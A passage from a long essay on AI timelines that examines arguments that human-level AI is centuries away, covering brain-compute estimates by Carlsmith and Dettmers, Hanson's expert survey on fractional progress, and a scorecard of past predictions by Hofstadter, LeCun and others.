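Understanding the brain may take longer than copying it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and video games and that engineers already understood. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the chip's wiring from photographs and built a simulation, so Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring map and a recording of every part, which neuroscientists want but don't have for the brain.

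In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each transistor contributes to a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games use these operations differently. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and applied several statistical methods to the activity of the whole chip. They found many patterns, but these did not explain how the chip processes information the way an engineer would.

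Some methods may work better on brains than on chips. Neurons come in many types, which gives researchers clues that identical transistors don't. A real scientist would also have designed programs to test the chip instead of watching it run games. Still, the experiment is good evidence that more data won't produce understanding without better theories.

It also shows that you can copy something without understanding it. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong because its builders knew how the transistors were connected and how a single transistor behaves. Similarly, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network that learned from recordings of mouse neurons and can predict how they will respond to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. These predictions don't explain how the neurons work, but they may be enough to copy them.

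### Birds and planes

Suppose premise 2 is true and the brain will remain a mystery until 2400. Human-level AI is centuries away only if engineers need to understand the brain first.

Allen and Greaves compared the brain to a bird. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because you also need to know how the parts work together. This is a good argument about simulating birds, but people managed to fly by building airplanes, without simulating a bird. Human-level AI may likewise not require simulating a brain.

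Kokotajlo develops this comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He imagines a skeptic in the late 1800s who says that birds flap while machines have fixed wings, that nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. All of this was true, but airplanes arrived soon afterwards. Kokotajlo and an assistant collected data on engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio had been rising for decades, and that powered flight came at about the time this ratio matched that of bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' insights explain who invented the airplane, but not why it was invented in that decade.

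His more general point is that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about whether human-level AI is easy or hard to build. Suppose engineers could reach human-level AI with a simple network ten times the size of a brain. Evolution would still have produced complicated brains, because a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. An animal that spent ten times as long in childhood would also be much more likely to be eaten. We should therefore expect the brain to be complicated, efficient and mysterious in either case.

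The brain's complexity rules out one quick route to AI. If neuroscientists had found that the brain was simple, engineers could have copied it, and AI would have been easy. The other routes are as likely as they were before neuroscientists looked.

Kokotajlo admits that one historical case is weak evidence, and says he would like to see a study of other attempts to build something that nature had built first. Spider silk, which manufacturers have spent decades trying to match, would support the opposite conclusion. Flight is also a single ability with an obvious test, whereas human-level AI needs a wide range of abilities, and airplanes still lack some that birds have, such as landing on a twig. The comparison therefore shows that premise 3 needs its own argument, but not that AI is near.

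The history of AI offers more direct evidence. Jordan told Gomes that the most successful learning algorithm was "definitely a step away from neural realism". He meant backpropagation, which starts from the error in a network's output and works back through the layers to calculate how much to change each parameter. Jordan thought it was pretty clear that the brain does nothing like this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes other differences. For example, a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate the complexity of a single biological neuron.

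Neuroscience did contribute a few rough ideas about the brain, most of them decades old. The first artificial neurons came from a simplified theory of real ones, and the networks that learned to recognize photographs use a design based on work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that a cat's visual system processes an image in stages, from lines to more complex shapes. Engineers didn't need a deep understanding of the brain to use these ideas. They don't deeply understand the networks they built either, because training found the parameters. Allen and Greaves assumed that someone would have to know how the software worked in order to create it, which was a natural assumption in 2011.

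Language models have since proved open mathematical conjectures and found answers in messy files, and neuroscientists can't explain how people do either. This doesn't refute premise 3, because the models don't yet match people in every ability. But a defender who says the remaining abilities require an understanding of the brain should say which abilities these are, and why engineers can't build them without that understanding, as they built the others.

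### What brains still do better

Kokotajlo explains that an argument from the brain's complexity must show both that human-level AI requires some feature of the brain and that engineers won't find a way to reproduce that feature soon.

Kokotajlo's own example is the ability to learn from little data. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. A model trained on 10 trillion words has had more than 100,000 times as many. Kokotajlo sketches how a skeptic could argue from this difference. Plenty of data exists for driving trucks, but a model can't learn to manage a company by bankrupting a million of them. The skeptic could add that if larger networks don't learn efficiently enough, and decades of research haven't solved the problem, solving it may take decades more. Kokotajlo thinks this is a good form of argument, but he doubts some of its claims.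 He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that airplanes needed the energy efficiency of birds.

There is some evidence on each side. Models learn slowly in training, but a trained model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in its instructions. Evolution also gives people a head start, so comparing a model with a child is less fair than it looks. In mathematics, models turned out not to need to learn as efficiently as people, because a program can check their attempts and they can practice as much as needed. Managing a company has no such checker. That is a real obstacle, but it comes from the expense of gaining experience, and it isn't clear that a map of the brain would help.

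Continual learning is probably a better example for the defense. People learn on the job for decades without forgetting how to read. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and if developers train it further on new material, it can lose some of what it learned before. Miller described the same difficulty in the brain. Current theories suggest that each synapse constantly adjusts how easily it can change, and that without this adjustment, people would either lose their memories quickly or struggle to form new ones. Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that his team had proposed giving artificial networks something like neuromodulators, the chemicals that help a brain adapt to new situations.

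Developers work around the problem by having agents write notes to read later and by training a new model every few months. These are clumsy substitutes for memory, but they may be enough for many jobs. If they aren't, engineers will need to solve this one problem, which they could do without understanding the rest of the brain.

Physical skill is humans' clearest remaining advantage over AI. At the end of 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not do useful household work with robots, although a toddler can pick up a dropped spoon from under a chair. Robots have far less data to learn from than language models because no one has recorded trillions of hand movements. But human-level AI only has to do intellectual tasks, so a machine that could do every desk job would count even if it could not fold a towel. Robots' clumsiness counts against human-level AI only if a mind needs a body to think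 well, and the progress of language models makes that harder to believe.

Some critics also say that machines lack reasoning or knowledge. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain, and the historian of science Matthew Cobb said that a maggot knows things about the world in a way that no computer does. They are right if they mean that computers work differently, but this is another requirement about process, and a machine could do the work without meeting it. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against any claim that networks can't work through a hard problem.

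Brains also use far less energy than AI systems, running on about 20 watts. This difference makes AI more expensive to run but doesn't prevent anyone from building it, much as high fuel bills don't prevent airlines from flying planes.

### A proof that learning cannot succeed

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no amount of engineering will overcome the difficulty. They accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but deny that anyone could produce one in practice by training it on examples of human behavior. If they are right, even an estimate of centuries is too optimistic.

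They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect data, in the form of situations paired with what a person might do in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds as a person might noticeably more often than random guessing would. The argument then runs:

1. If some method could always find such a program efficiently, it could also be used to solve a class of problems known as NP-hard.
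2. Almost all computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. As the problems get bigger, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of their size.
3. Therefore no efficient method can always find such a program.

The proof of the first step seems mathematically sound, but the word "always" is a problem. Michael Guerzhoy replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. The proof covers every pattern of behavior that a short program could generate, including some that are hopeless to learn. For example, a short program can produce a well-encrypted message that looks like random noise to anyone without the key. A method that had to work on every pattern would have to crack such codes. People don't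 behave like encrypted messages, so a method could fail on those and still learn human behavior.

This problem is worse because the proof only requires the engineer's program to beat random guessing, and language models already do far better than that when they predict what people will write next. If the proof ruled out learning human behavior as a whole, it would also rule out learning to predict writing, because nothing in it depends on how writing differs from other behavior. Van Rooij and her colleagues therefore couldn't resolve the problem by answering that writing is only a small part of human behavior.

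Guerzhoy also points out that real learning systems start with biases that suit them to some patterns more than others. Children do too, and with brains that evolution has prepared for the task, they learn human behavior from far less data than any language model. A proof about human-level AI would have to show that engineers can't give a machine good enough starting biases. Van Rooij and her colleagues haven't shown that, and the neuroscientists' estimates don't bear on it.

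## Two calculations that give centuries

Two other arguments that human-level AI is a century or more away rely on calculations. In the first, someone estimates how much computing a brain does and when computers will match it. In the second, AI researchers say how far their field has come in 20 years, and someone calculates how long the rest of the way to human level will take at the same pace.

### How much computing a brain does

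Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, made a careful attempt at the first of these calculations for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

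Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up what the brain's parts do. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the arithmetic. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, sending a signal to its synapses each time, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to compute each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires, which also comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range. The brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, may matter a great deal, but most are slow or imprecise, so he doubts that they would take much computation.

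The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare weight, neurons or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output in more detail imply 10^16 to 10^20. Such a wide range isn't much help, and Carlsmith gives this method less weight.

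The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses 20 watts, enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. For example, a computer might need many operations to imitate something the brain does in a single step.

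The communication method uses the amount of information that parts of the brain send each other to estimate how much the brain computes. Carlsmith only sketches this method and hasn't vetted the estimates.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that the job needs more than 10^21. He warns that the science is far from settled and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have supplied 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

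### A figure a million times higher

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain does 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound because he had left out most of the chemistry inside cells.

Nearly all of his total comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. He treats each one as a small neural network with about 100,000 synapses and about 1,000 dendrites (the fibers that receive signals), each with ten branches. He follows both synapses and branches over five time steps, so updating one cell once takes 100,000 × 5 × 10,000 × 5, or 2.5 × 10^10, operations. If 100 million such cells update a few hundred times a second, the total is about 10^21 operations per second.

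This multiplication is hard to justify because it pairs every synapse with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one. A computer could add up what each branch receives from its own synapses and then combine the branches, which takes something like 100,000 + 10,000 steps instead of 100,000 × 10,000. That change alone cuts the total about 9,000-fold, to roughly 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Assigning nearly all the brain's computing to the cerebellum is also odd, because a few people born without one can still hold a conversation.

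Even a correct count of what the brain does wouldn't be a lower bound on what AI needs. Carlsmith compares his estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to bridge the river, but a better design might need far fewer. Dettmers thinks it naive to expect a better design, because evolution has made the brain process information as well as it can on the calories available. That may be true, but engineers aren't limited to those calories.

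To get a date, Dettmers compared his figure for the brain with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work. By his estimate, the brain was nearly two million times faster, a gap of 21 doublings. He got 2037 from what he called Moore's Law, 2053 if computing power doubles every 1.8 years, and 2078 if it doubles every three. (Moore's Law usually means a doubling every two years, which would give about 2057.) He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic because memory, networks and electricity were becoming bottlenecks, and he told a commenter that AGI would take at least a century. Even this pessimistic calculation gives about one century, not several. In December 2025 he published a post called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, whose title fits a claim of "never" rather than "centuries away".

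Computing power has so far grown faster than Dettmers forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the training lasted 300 days, the machines averaged about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about a fiftieth of his figure for the brain. They did this on neural networks, the kind of work he expected slow connections to hamper most. AI developers covered about 15 of his 21 doublings in ten years, 1.5 times as fast as his most optimistic schedule, partly by spending far more money and using less precise arithmetic. Neither can go on forever, but only six doublings remain.

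### Imitating one neuron

A better reason to take high figures seriously comes from a 2021 paper in which David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to imitate a single neuron from a rat's cortex. They started with a detailed computer model of the cell, fed it many patterns of incoming signals, and trained an artificial network to predict its response with millisecond precision. A good imitation needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from that one type of receptor.

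Human neurons seem even harder to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks of different depths, each with 128 units per layer. At every depth, the network predicted a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron of the same type. The human cells have larger, more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

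Carlsmith acknowledges that a model like Beniaguev's could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the same as Dettmers's figure. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times the most Carlsmith had allowed for deciding whether a neuron fires.

However, imitating a part exactly can take much more computation than doing that part's job. The MOS 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, has 3,510 transistors and ran at about a million cycles a second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 3.5 billion operations a second. But an addition took the chip at least two cycles, so it could do at most half a million additions of very small numbers a second. Counting transistors therefore gives a figure about 7,000 times too high for what the chip could do.

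The same could be true of neurons, and Carlsmith lists their noise and redundancy among the reasons his own range may be too high. But engineers designed the chip so that the quirks of its transistors wouldn't affect a program, while neurons evolved under no such constraint, so the brain may use their quirks. Nobody yet knows how much of a neuron's behavior matters to thought, so 10^21 remains possible, though unlikely.

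### A lifetime of computing

These estimates can also be compared with the computation used to train a model. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s their brain has done the equivalent of about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain's computing speed.

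| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | Over a billion seconds (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, bottom of the mechanistic range | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15, probably enough according to Carlsmith | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17, top of the mechanistic range | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21, Dettmers | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

By Carlsmith's estimate, developers passed the amount of computing a human brain does in a lifetime several years ago, so a lack of computing power can't be what puts human-level AI centuries away. Even by Dettmers's estimate, Grok 4 fell short by a factor of 2,000, or about eleven doublings, which would take about 22 years at one doubling every two years.

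The table is equally a problem for anyone who thinks computing power is enough. By Carlsmith's estimate, GPT-4 had 20 lifetimes' worth of computing power, yet it couldn't be relied on to do an afternoon's office work. Carlsmith says his estimates don't imply human-level AI anytime soon, because someone still has to create the software, and for a neural network that means finding the right training as well as paying for it.

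A lifetime may also be the wrong comparison. A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a model's parameters usually start as random numbers. If training has to repeat much of evolution's search, it will need far more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody knows how much of that search it can skip. Evolution is a better basis than the complexity of a single neuron for arguing that computing power puts human-level AI centuries away.

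### Five percent in twenty years

The second calculation uses past progress in AI instead of the brain. The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI, a field he had known well, and guessed that it had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. Colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson inferred that the rest would probably take at least a century at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries."

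Over the next five years he put the question to other experts he met, about 15 people in all. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because looking back, it is easy to pick out an area that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which its editors later updated, collects the answers. Here are ten of them, with the time each one implies at a constant rate:

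| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
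| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | AI in general | 5% | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Kelley's entry is directly relevant to the claim about unstructured data. Kelley and Boden, the philosopher of creativity, both estimated 5% progress in 20 years. At that rate, 100% would take 400 years, of which 380 remain.

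The answers are rough. Cardie and Kautz both described language, but their estimates differed by a factor of two, which changes the wait by a century. In 2016, Open Philanthropy listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" among the samples not selected by objective criteria. Assuming a constant rate is a bigger problem than the sample, because small changes in the rate make an enormous difference to the wait.

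Suppose progress starts at the average rate for those 20 years, 0.25% of the distance a year, and the rate doubles every five years. After t years, the additional distance covered, as a percentage of the whole, is:

0.25 × (5 / ln 2) × (2^(t/5) − 1)

Setting this equal to the remaining 95 gives t ≈ 29. The same report of 5% in 20 years is therefore compatible with a wait of either 380 years or 29. Researchers can also very easily underestimate this kind of progress while they are making it. Twenty years into the 29, they would have covered only about a third of the total distance, and most would probably say they had a long way to go.

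Kelley had noticed acceleration, but only in the previous two or three years. Dollar had noticed some in robotic grasping. Mitchell and Shanahan had noticed none, and others thought progress was slowing. So the survey supports neither a doubling every five years nor a constant rate for the next four centuries.

The growth of computing power is another reason to doubt the constant rate. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, so researchers made their 5% of progress while their computers became a thousand times faster. Another 380 years of such growth would bring 19 more thousandfold increases, making computers 10^57 times as powerful. No such computer is physically possible, and a brain achieves human-level intelligence on 20 watts. Hanson could answer that researchers were mostly short of ideas, so computing power is the wrong thing to extrapolate.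 But then the forecast depends on how fast people will have ideas, and a percentage from 2012 is little help in predicting that.

### The larger survey, and Hanson's defense

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's answers with 107 responses from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The researchers reported how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts extrapolated each answer at a constant rate, took the median, and counted the years from 2020.

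| Group | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 people | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

The method is the same in every row, but the answers range from 24 to 372 years. Hanson suggested that experience might explain much of the difference, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Experience does explain part of it, though eight people are too few to determine how much. The experienced group's figure was still well under half of Hanson's.

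Experience could lead to longer estimates for two reasons. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, as Hanson would expect, or progress may have sped up, so that veterans include many slow years in their average. Suppose a field covered 0.1% of the distance to human-level ability each year for 15 years, then 1% a year for five. A veteran of all 20 years has seen 6.5% and infers another 288 years. Someone who joined for the last five years infers about 94, and is right if the recent pace holds. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating, which favors the second explanation.

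In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson defends asking researchers about past progress instead of asking them to guess a date. He argues that people who think about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and become overconfident. People say yes when asked whether they will have a happy marriage, but when asked about next week with their current partner, they think of everything that could go wrong. Similarly, a researcher who has spent 20 years on one hard problem knows exactly which obstacles remain, so Hanson trusts that researcher's report of past progress more than a guess at a date. He also points out that respondents to one survey put the loss of most jobs much later than the arrival of computers that can do nearly everything, and these answers are hard to reconcile.

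He also thinks innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with few big jumps. On that view, a field that is 5% of the way to human level is very unlikely to cover the rest suddenly. In 2019 he saw AlphaGo as impressive but in line with earlier surprises, and the boom around it as similar to earlier booms.

This is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But Hanson adds the condition that the future must resemble the past in its problems, tools, people and incentives, and that condition has failed. A researcher in 2012 knew the obstacles facing hand-built programs for language or analogy. Most people in those fields now use large networks trained on text, so knowing why the old tools stalled was much less useful for predicting the new ones.

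### Rechecking the answers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revisited Hanson's oldest entries in a comment on a May 2022 LessWrong post. To test analogical reasoning, he gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, in which a program is shown how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. The model got nine right. It failed on "a becomes ab, so what does z become?", answering "z b" where Christiano presumed the intended answer was "z y".

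Ten puzzles are a small test, and analogy covers much more than strings of letters. But at Mitchell's constant rate, another ten years should have added 2.5% of the distance. Christiano also thought that language processing had come much further since 2013 than in the 20 years before. He called the whole method crazy and noted that he had objected to it years earlier, so his complaint wasn't only hindsight.

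By 2026, the evidence on language is stronger. At Cardie's rate of 20% in 20 years, the field would now be about 33% of the way to human level. Models pass licensing exams and write prose that trained writers admire, so it would be strange to describe them as only a third of the way there, even though they are still weak in long fiction and in less common languages.

The comparison is even clearer for big data analysis. Kelley's answer implies just under 8% progress by 2026 at a constant rate, and only about 11.5% if the rate doubled every five years. Yet the best models already score slightly above human practitioners on KramaBench. That test doesn't cover the whole field, and some of the score may come from memorization, but memorization would have to account for nearly all of it for either forecast to hold.

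Pessimism about robotic grasping has held up better. Christiano thought grasping had probably advanced by more than 10% of the distance in a decade, but robots still couldn't do household chores at the end of 2025. That doesn't delay human-level AI if the term covers only intellectual work.

Husfeldt's entry, on explanations that people can understand, is harder to judge. Chatbots can explain a tax form, often well. But Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without an ordinary paper, so mathematicians who knew the theorem was true still had to work out why.

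## How the predictions have fared

Christiano could recheck Hanson's survey only roughly, because nobody had specified what being 5% of the way to human level would look like. A forecast is much easier to score if it gives a date and describes an event that both sides would recognize. Readers can score "no company will carry passengers across a city without a driver before 2020", but not "computers will never really understand traffic". They should score the forecast as worded, even if the forecaster later adds a condition, such as that the city must have snow.

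Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome shows very little about whether a probability was right. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Collectively, the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years. Machines still couldn't do that after nine years, but that doesn't make the researchers wrong, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

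The standard way to score probabilities is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% gets 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better to say 50% every time.

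Surveys mostly report medians, the dates by which the group thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the chance is the same every year, an event with a median wait of m years has a chance of 1 − 2^(−t/m) of happening within t years. An early arrival doesn't refute a median, but the formula shows roughly how much it should surprise the group.

### Skeptics on chess, traffic and tables

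Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist surprised by EMI's mazurkas, had already been wrong about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter had assumed that a machine with one impressive ability would have the others too. People make the same mistake today if they conclude that a machine that proves theorems must be able to run a company.

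In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter said he had expected it to take hundreds of years before anything came close to a human mind, and that recent progress had shaken some of his most basic beliefs. Nobody can yet say whether that expectation was wrong, partly because "close" is so vague. His change of mind is some evidence against it, since he had thought about minds and machines for half a century and had no wish to be persuaded. But his alarm doesn't measure how close machines are to a human mind, and he may have been too impressed by chatbots.

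In their most famous example, from the 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane wrote that a driver turning left across traffic has to deal with so much at once that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the turn. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines* quotes the passage and takes it to mean that nobody could automate driving in traffic. In 2004 the evidence supported them. That year, the best entry in a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert failed after less than eight miles. But since 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has carried members of the public around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, on trips that include left turns.

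Levy and Murnane said that writing such software was "at present" enormously difficult, which was true. They were also right that the rules were hard to imagine, and engineers got around the problem by training networks on recorded driving instead of writing down everything a driver does. The prediction is wrong only in the version other people repeat, that computers would never manage the turn.

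Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a firmer prediction in 2022. If you push a table, the object on top moves with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that within months GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object, and that GPT-4 could do so easily. LeCun was wrong, but he deserves some credit for making a prediction that anyone could test in a minute.

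### A novel, a song and a mathematics contest

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, including writing a bestselling story, producing a hit song and succeeding in a mathematics contest.

Researchers expected a machine to produce fiction "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list by 2049. No machine-written novel is known to have made the list. "Good enough" is hard to score because sales are a poor measure of a book's quality. By 2023, researchers expected this milestone within ten years.

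They expected AI to produce a song good enough for the US Top 40, as a finished audio file, by late 2027. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, which can take only a few thousand sales. The Top 40 is far harder to reach, and the forecast date is still a year away.

The mathematics contest was the Putnam, a very hard competition for university students, and the median predicted date for machines to match its best entrants was 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. The result is self-reported, and the problems had been public for almost a year. But machines have since proved open conjectures, so it would be unreasonable to doubt that they can solve Putnam problems.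 The median predicted wait was 33.8 years, and the result came after about nine and a half. By the formula above, the chance of its coming that early was about 18%.

A later forecast did worse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger survey from 2023. Respondents estimated when a machine could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median forecast was 27 years. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, came less than three years later, which had a chance of about 7% under that forecast. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't meet the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided Claude through it. The Navier–Stokes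 solution does if OpenAI intervened as little as it says. Even if that solution doesn't qualify, Astra solved several Erdős problems without guidance, some of them decades old.

The same advances produced both early arrivals, so together they count as one large surprise about mathematics. If they had been independent, the chance of both would have been about 1%.

The researchers seem to have overestimated how hard mathematics would be for machines but underestimated how hard it would be to fold laundry. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by early 2022, but at the end of 2025 most experts agreed that robots could not yet do useful household chores. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that the expected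 dates for 15 had moved later.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, made a skeptical prediction that held up. He wrote that he could "confidently predict" that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He had defined the term unusually well, as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of American occupations, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Many of those occupations involve physical work, such as plumbing, and no machine is close to matching the median worker in them.

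The survey dates in the table are medians, so "failed" there means that the event came so early that the forecast was badly off.

| Made in | Prediction | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Failed |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane: the rules for a left turn in traffic are hard to imagine | Driverless taxis make the turn, mostly without such rules | Untestable as worded, failed as people repeat it |
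| 2016 | Survey: bestselling novel by 2049 | No known case | Standing |
| 2016 | Survey: Top 40 song by 2027 | Not yet due | Standing |
| 2016 | Survey: Putnam competition by 2050 | DeepSeek reported it in 2025 | Failed |
| 2016 | Muehlhauser: no high-level machine intelligence within ten years | None exists by his definition | Correct |
| 2022 | LeCun: no model will learn from text that objects move with a table | GPT-3.5 could usually say so within months | Failed |
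| 2023 | Survey: a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem by 2050 | Several solved in 2026 | Failed |
| Before 2023 | Hofstadter: hundreds of years before anything comes close to a human mind | He has given up this view | Untestable for now |

The skeptics in this table did best when they predicted that machines would not soon be able to do nearly everything, and badly when they said a particular ability was out of reach. The table can't show how often skeptics are wrong in general, because these are famous predictions, and people remember a prediction partly because it went wrong.

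### Two tests that fell within months

Researchers design benchmarks to last, so how quickly models master them is a check on expectations. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

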